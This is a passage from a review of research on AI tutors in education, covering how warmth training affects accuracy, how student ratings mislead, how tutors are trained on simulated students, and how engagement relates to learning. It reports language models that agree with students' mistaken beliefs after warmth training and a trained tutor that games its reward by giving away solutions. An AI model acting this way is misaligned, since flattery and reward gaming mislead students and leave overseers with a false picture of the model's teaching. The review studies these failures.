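Some evidence comes from students' ordinary use of a tutor. Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, studied 1,718 moments when students in a university course on AI were still confused after the tutor had tried to help. When the tutor's next answer contained an analogy, comparison or example, students showed signs of understanding 21% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. The odds of students showing signs of understanding were about a fifth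 lower for every extra 100 words in the answer.

These figures come from only 90 answers with an analogy, comparison or example, and many of those may have been examples of code. "Understanding" also included students who wrote "got it" or changed the subject without expressing more confusion. A student who accepted that bacteria learn and moved on would have counted as understanding.

### A tutor with a warm manner

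Training a tutor to sound friendlier may also change what it tells students, even if the developer doesn't ask it to use more metaphors. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, including GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 answers from real ChatGPT conversations to be more empathetic, informal and validating, while keeping the content the same. They then trained each model on the warmer answers and compared it with the original model on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories.

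The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to 11 points when users stated a mistaken belief along with the question, and to about 12 points when they also expressed an emotion. The paper's abstract gives a larger range, 10 to 30 points, but the averages better reflect the typical effect.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same answers, which were direct, concise and neutral. The cold models mostly did as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not cause the damage. The warm models' shorter answers did not explain it either, since a gap of 7.0 points remained after adjusting for length. Apart from the smallest model's score on one test, the warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily miss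 the problem.

Suppose a student writes, "I'm so lost. Is it because the bacteria learned to fight the drug?" The warm models did worst on messages like this, which combine a mistaken belief with distress. A warm tutor might reassure her by agreeing, even if it never used the metaphor itself.

Nobody has run this test with tutors and scientific misconceptions, and the models tested date from 2024. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, had smaller and less consistent effects. Companies with more elaborate training may avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both together, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly but honestly, such as skilled therapists.

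There is little evidence that warmth helps students learn, which might have justified some loss of accuracy. In the conversations that Sharmin and colleagues analysed, students showed understanding after 10% of the answers that offered encouragement or acknowledged their difficulty, and after 12% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers also describe earlier experiments on AI feedback. In one, praise and emojis made students less angry and discouraged but did not necessarily improve engagement or the quality of their work. In another, praise and encouragement improved shallow retention but not transfer.

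The best overview of such experiments is a November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University. They collected 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 that tested cause and effect well enough to rely on. Of the 868 papers in the latest round, 201 were randomised trials or similar comparisons, but only 32 met that standard. Schwartz (2026) writes in *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, an Education Week report on the review, that almost all the uses that looked promising came with caveats.

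The review's strictness is valuable because looser summaries have misled people. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit of research summarising the evidence for AI in education. The audit found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

None of the experiments in the 52 papers was designed to test anthropomorphic metaphor, but a few varied the tutor's manner or apparent identity. In one, 199 American college students received feedback from GPT-5. Some got the correct answer and an explanation immediately, while others got encouragement, prompts and hints first. The second group felt more encouraged and more independent but scored lower on the test afterwards. Because these students got encouragement and also waited longer for the answer, we can't tell which caused the differences. In another experiment, 241 German pupils used either ordinary ChatGPT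 or a version that added prompts about why the subject was useful or how to study it. Neither addition significantly increased pupils' interest, effort or knowledge. In a third, adults received identical AI-written feedback on their code, but some were told that a person had written it. After correction for multiple comparisons, this group was not significantly more engaged than those who knew it came from an AI.

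### Would anyone notice that bacteria don't learn?

Developers who judge a tutor by asking students whether they liked it may misjudge how much it teaches. In four of the experiments described by Walker and colleagues, students' liking was a poor predictor of their learning.

| Who took part | What they used | What they liked better | What they learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 344 pupils in England | A chatbot, note-taking or both | The chatbot | Least with the chatbot alone |
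| 124 biology majors | A text chatbot, a chatbot with pictures or a textbook search | Both chatbots, which felt easier and more engaging | Lowest scores with the text chatbot |
| 50 trainee teachers in Germany | A chatbot or Excel | The chatbot | No significant difference |
| 58 American high-school students | An interactive AI textbook or a static one | The interactive one | More with the interactive one |

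In the last experiment, students enjoyed the AI more and learned more from it, so a popular tutor isn't necessarily a poor one. But a developer who knew only what students preferred could not have distinguished the first result from the last. A developer relying on student approval would almost certainly miss the problem with "the bacteria learn to fight back". A student who doesn't know about chance mutations can't complain that the tutor left them out, and may find the explanation perfectly clear.

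Teachers are better judges of teaching, and Google has used them extensively to judge LearnLM, its version of Gemini adapted for education. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (2024), raters compared conversations on five broad criteria, including which tutor was "most like an excellent human tutor". They significantly preferred an early version of LearnLM to Gemini 1.0 on four of the five. In *Evaluating Gemini in an arena for learning* (2025), educators compared tutors from several companies. One praised Gemini 2.5 Pro for encouraging her to try the assignment herself, and another realized that a rival tutor had been intimidating.

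These comments concern qualities that matter, but a misleading metaphor could pass the same test. Excellent human tutors also tell pupils that things want and learn. Most of the trainee teachers studied by Tempelmann and colleagues used some intuitive language of this kind when writing for a child, and they almost never marked it as figurative. A teacher may therefore recognise the bacteria metaphor as something she would say. She would be more likely to object if she had to state on the rating form what a pupil who took every sentence literally would believe.

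Rating forms can also favour a human-like tone directly. The form in *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) counts "What should we do next?" as more empathetic than "What should you do next?". *PEARL* (2026) describes a tutor-training reward covering eight qualities, including accuracy and emotional support. When such scores are added up, a kind but slightly misleading answer can still score well, depending on how much weight each quality has.

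Google has also had tutors check LearnLM's messages. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools were randomly assigned to get help with mathematics through either pre-written hints or chat sessions with LearnLM or a human tutor. Seventeen expert tutors read every message LearnLM drafted and could edit or replace it before it reached a pupil. They approved 76.4% of the messages unchanged or after changing only one or two characters, usually to delete or change an emoji. One tutor thought the emojis seemed "a bit fake" and that pupils noticed.

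Google reports five factual errors in 3,617 messages, but the tutors later checked for errors only in the messages they had edited or rewritten, so any error they had approved would not have been counted. This may matter little in school mathematics, where an expert can usually see that an answer is wrong. In biology, though, a tutor might read "learn to fight back" as shorthand and approve it.

The trial's test of learning would be a better check. After a session with LearnLM, pupils answered the first question on the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone. Google calls this a clear advantage, but the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so the human tutors may have done just as well. A question about which bacteria in a dish will survive would reveal the misconception about resistance, whether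 or not a tutor had noticed the metaphor.

*LearnLM* (2024) describes work on making Gemini follow instructions about how to teach. A school could instruct such a tutor to give the literal cause after every metaphor, though someone would still have to check that it did.

### Rewarding what the student does next

Developers can also train a tutor on what students do after its explanations. Training usually needs thousands of conversations, so researchers have mostly used simulated students. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, collected several possible replies at each point in a mathematics tutoring conversation and gave each reply a score:

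score = ½ × chance that the student's next answer is correct + ½ × quality of teaching

A model of student behaviour estimated the chance, and GPT-4o rated the quality from 0 to 1, taking into account accuracy, useful hints and encouragement. When the scores of two replies differed by more than 0.1, the researchers used the replies as a training pair and treated the higher-scoring one as better.

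A student model predicted a correct answer after 65% of the trained tutor's replies, compared with 49% of GPT-4o's and 45% of the human tutors'. GPT-4o rated the trained tutor's teaching about as highly as its own. But the same student model had helped choose the training pairs, so the improvement may partly reflect that model's quirks. Scarlatos and colleagues acknowledge that their study's main limitation is the lack of real students.

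Suppose a tutor trained with this method explains antibiotic resistance and then asks, "So what happens if doctors prescribe the drug too often?" A student who thinks bacteria learn will correctly answer that resistance spreads. If the predicted chance of a correct answer is 80% after the metaphor and 50% after the longer literal explanation, and GPT-4o rates both explanations 0.9, the metaphor scores 0.85 and the literal explanation 0.70. Training then makes the metaphor more common.

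If GPT-4o lowered its rating to 0.5 because the metaphor was misleading, the scores would be 0.65 and 0.70. That gap is too small for a training pair, so training would neither reward nor discourage the metaphor. The method would reliably discourage it only if the tutor asked a question that a student with the misconception would get wrong, or if the judge heavily penalized misleading wording.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor through whole conversations with a simulated student. A later paper by some of the same researchers explains that they tested the student on the problem it had just discussed, with the tutor's words still available. The tutor could earn the reward most easily by giving the answer away, so they needed a penalty to discourage this. The test would not expose a problem with the metaphor either.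 If asked why bacteria become resistant, the student could repeat that bacteria learn, and any mark would depend on whether the answer key accepted it.

The later paper, by Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changes the test. The simulated student now faces a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story, and can see its own part of the conversation but not the tutor's. It attempts the new problem 16 times before the conversation and 16 times after it. When its results improve, the tutor's reward depends on

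learning gain = (share correct after − share correct before) ÷ (1 − share correct before)

A student who goes from 4 correct attempts to 10 has improved from 0.25 to 0.625, so the gain is 0.375 ÷ 0.75, or 0.5. The formula measures how much of the possible improvement the student made.

An AI judge also checks whether the tutor gives away the solution or states anything false, including by confirming a student's mistake. A tutor that does either gets a fixed penalty, whatever the student learned. Without these checks, the trained tutor gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, although doing so no longer increased the reward. Macina and colleagues conclude that a tutor will keep doing something that doesn't reduce its reward. It would likewise keep using a metaphor that neither helped nor hurt the student on the test.

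This design comes closest to catching "the bacteria learn to fight back". With the check for false statements, a lively style can't make up for an error, and a warm tutor would also be penalised for agreeing with a distressed student's false claim. But the judge might treat "learn" as shorthand, as an expert might, and the new problem would then have to expose the misconception. Asking which insects survive the first spraying of a pesticide would expose it, but asking whether heavy spraying leads to resistance would not.

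The simulated student may be an even greater obstacle. Macina and colleagues used Llama 3.1, a small model from 2024, because it makes real mistakes in mathematics, so they don't have to be faked. But a language model has probably been trained on many correct explanations of antibiotic resistance. It might be told that bacteria learn and still correctly identify which ones survive, while a sixteen-year-old would be misled.

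One solution is to train the simulator on human behaviour. *StudentSim* (2026) did this for chess and rewarded the tutor when the simulator's moves improved. In a study with people, this tutor did better than one trained with GPT-5.4 playing the student. A biology version would need many records of what real students believe before and after reading different explanations.

The mathematics tutor also changed in ways that no one had specifically rewarded. It more than doubled how often it asked students to justify their answers, which might reveal a belief that bacteria learn. It also no longer withdrew its help gradually to let students work alone, probably because each conversation covered only one problem and the benefit would have come later. Similarly, if students are tested straight after the lesson, the reward won't reflect misconceptions that cause confusion later, when the class reaches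 evolution.

### A tutor that nobody uses

A somewhat misleading tutor that students use every day might do more good than an accurate one they close after two minutes. In Education Week's *Artificial Intelligence What the Research Says* (2026), Kraft lists high attendance, sustained tutoring and strong relationships as the basic elements of successful tutoring, and warns that AI cannot ensure any of them.

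Some experiments support the idea that engagement helps. In one trial described by Walker and colleagues, 770 Taiwanese high-school students used an AI tutor during a five-month programming course. Some got practice problems in an order adapted to how they were working, and the rest got a fixed order from easy to hard. The students given the adapted order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam without AI, possibly because they were more engaged. Both groups had the same tutor, so a livelier way of talking could not have caused the difference.

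But more activity does not always lead to more learning. When American teachers received AI summaries of their pupils' progress, the pupils started and finished more assignments, but their scores did not significantly improve. In a Turkish online economics course with nearly 29,000 students, personalised messages with feedback, encouragement and study advice led more students to sit the final exam. The messages slightly raised midterm scores but did not significantly affect final scores.

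An AI tutor can also use up study time without teaching more. In a trial with nearly 7,000 American pupils, a tutor that offered hints and explanations slowed them down, so they completed fewer practice questions, and it did not improve their overall results on a later test. A long, entertaining explanation could have the same effect.

In *The education of an AI skeptic*, the economist Deming (2026) is somewhat optimistic after reading more than 75 studies, mostly randomised trials, but he also worries that AI makes it too easy to get an answer without effort. If students return to a tutor because it makes a subject feel easy, how often they return is a poor measure of how much they learn.

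In the British trial, pupils became frustrated when LearnLM kept asking them to explain answers they already had, and one tutor recalled that they "lost complete interest in the question". Of the tutors' edits, 44% changed the pace to avoid this, and about 20% changed the tone or personality. Letting pupils move on sooner might therefore do more to keep them working than describing atoms as if they had feelings.

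Schools can also make sure that students use a tutor, even if it writes plainly. In a 2026 trial with 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone, teachers built Google's Guided Learning tool into half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked with it in pairs, on goals set by the teacher, and discussed the work as a class. Pupils in these classes scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in mathematics than those with ordinary lessons, although pupils who were already strong gained more.
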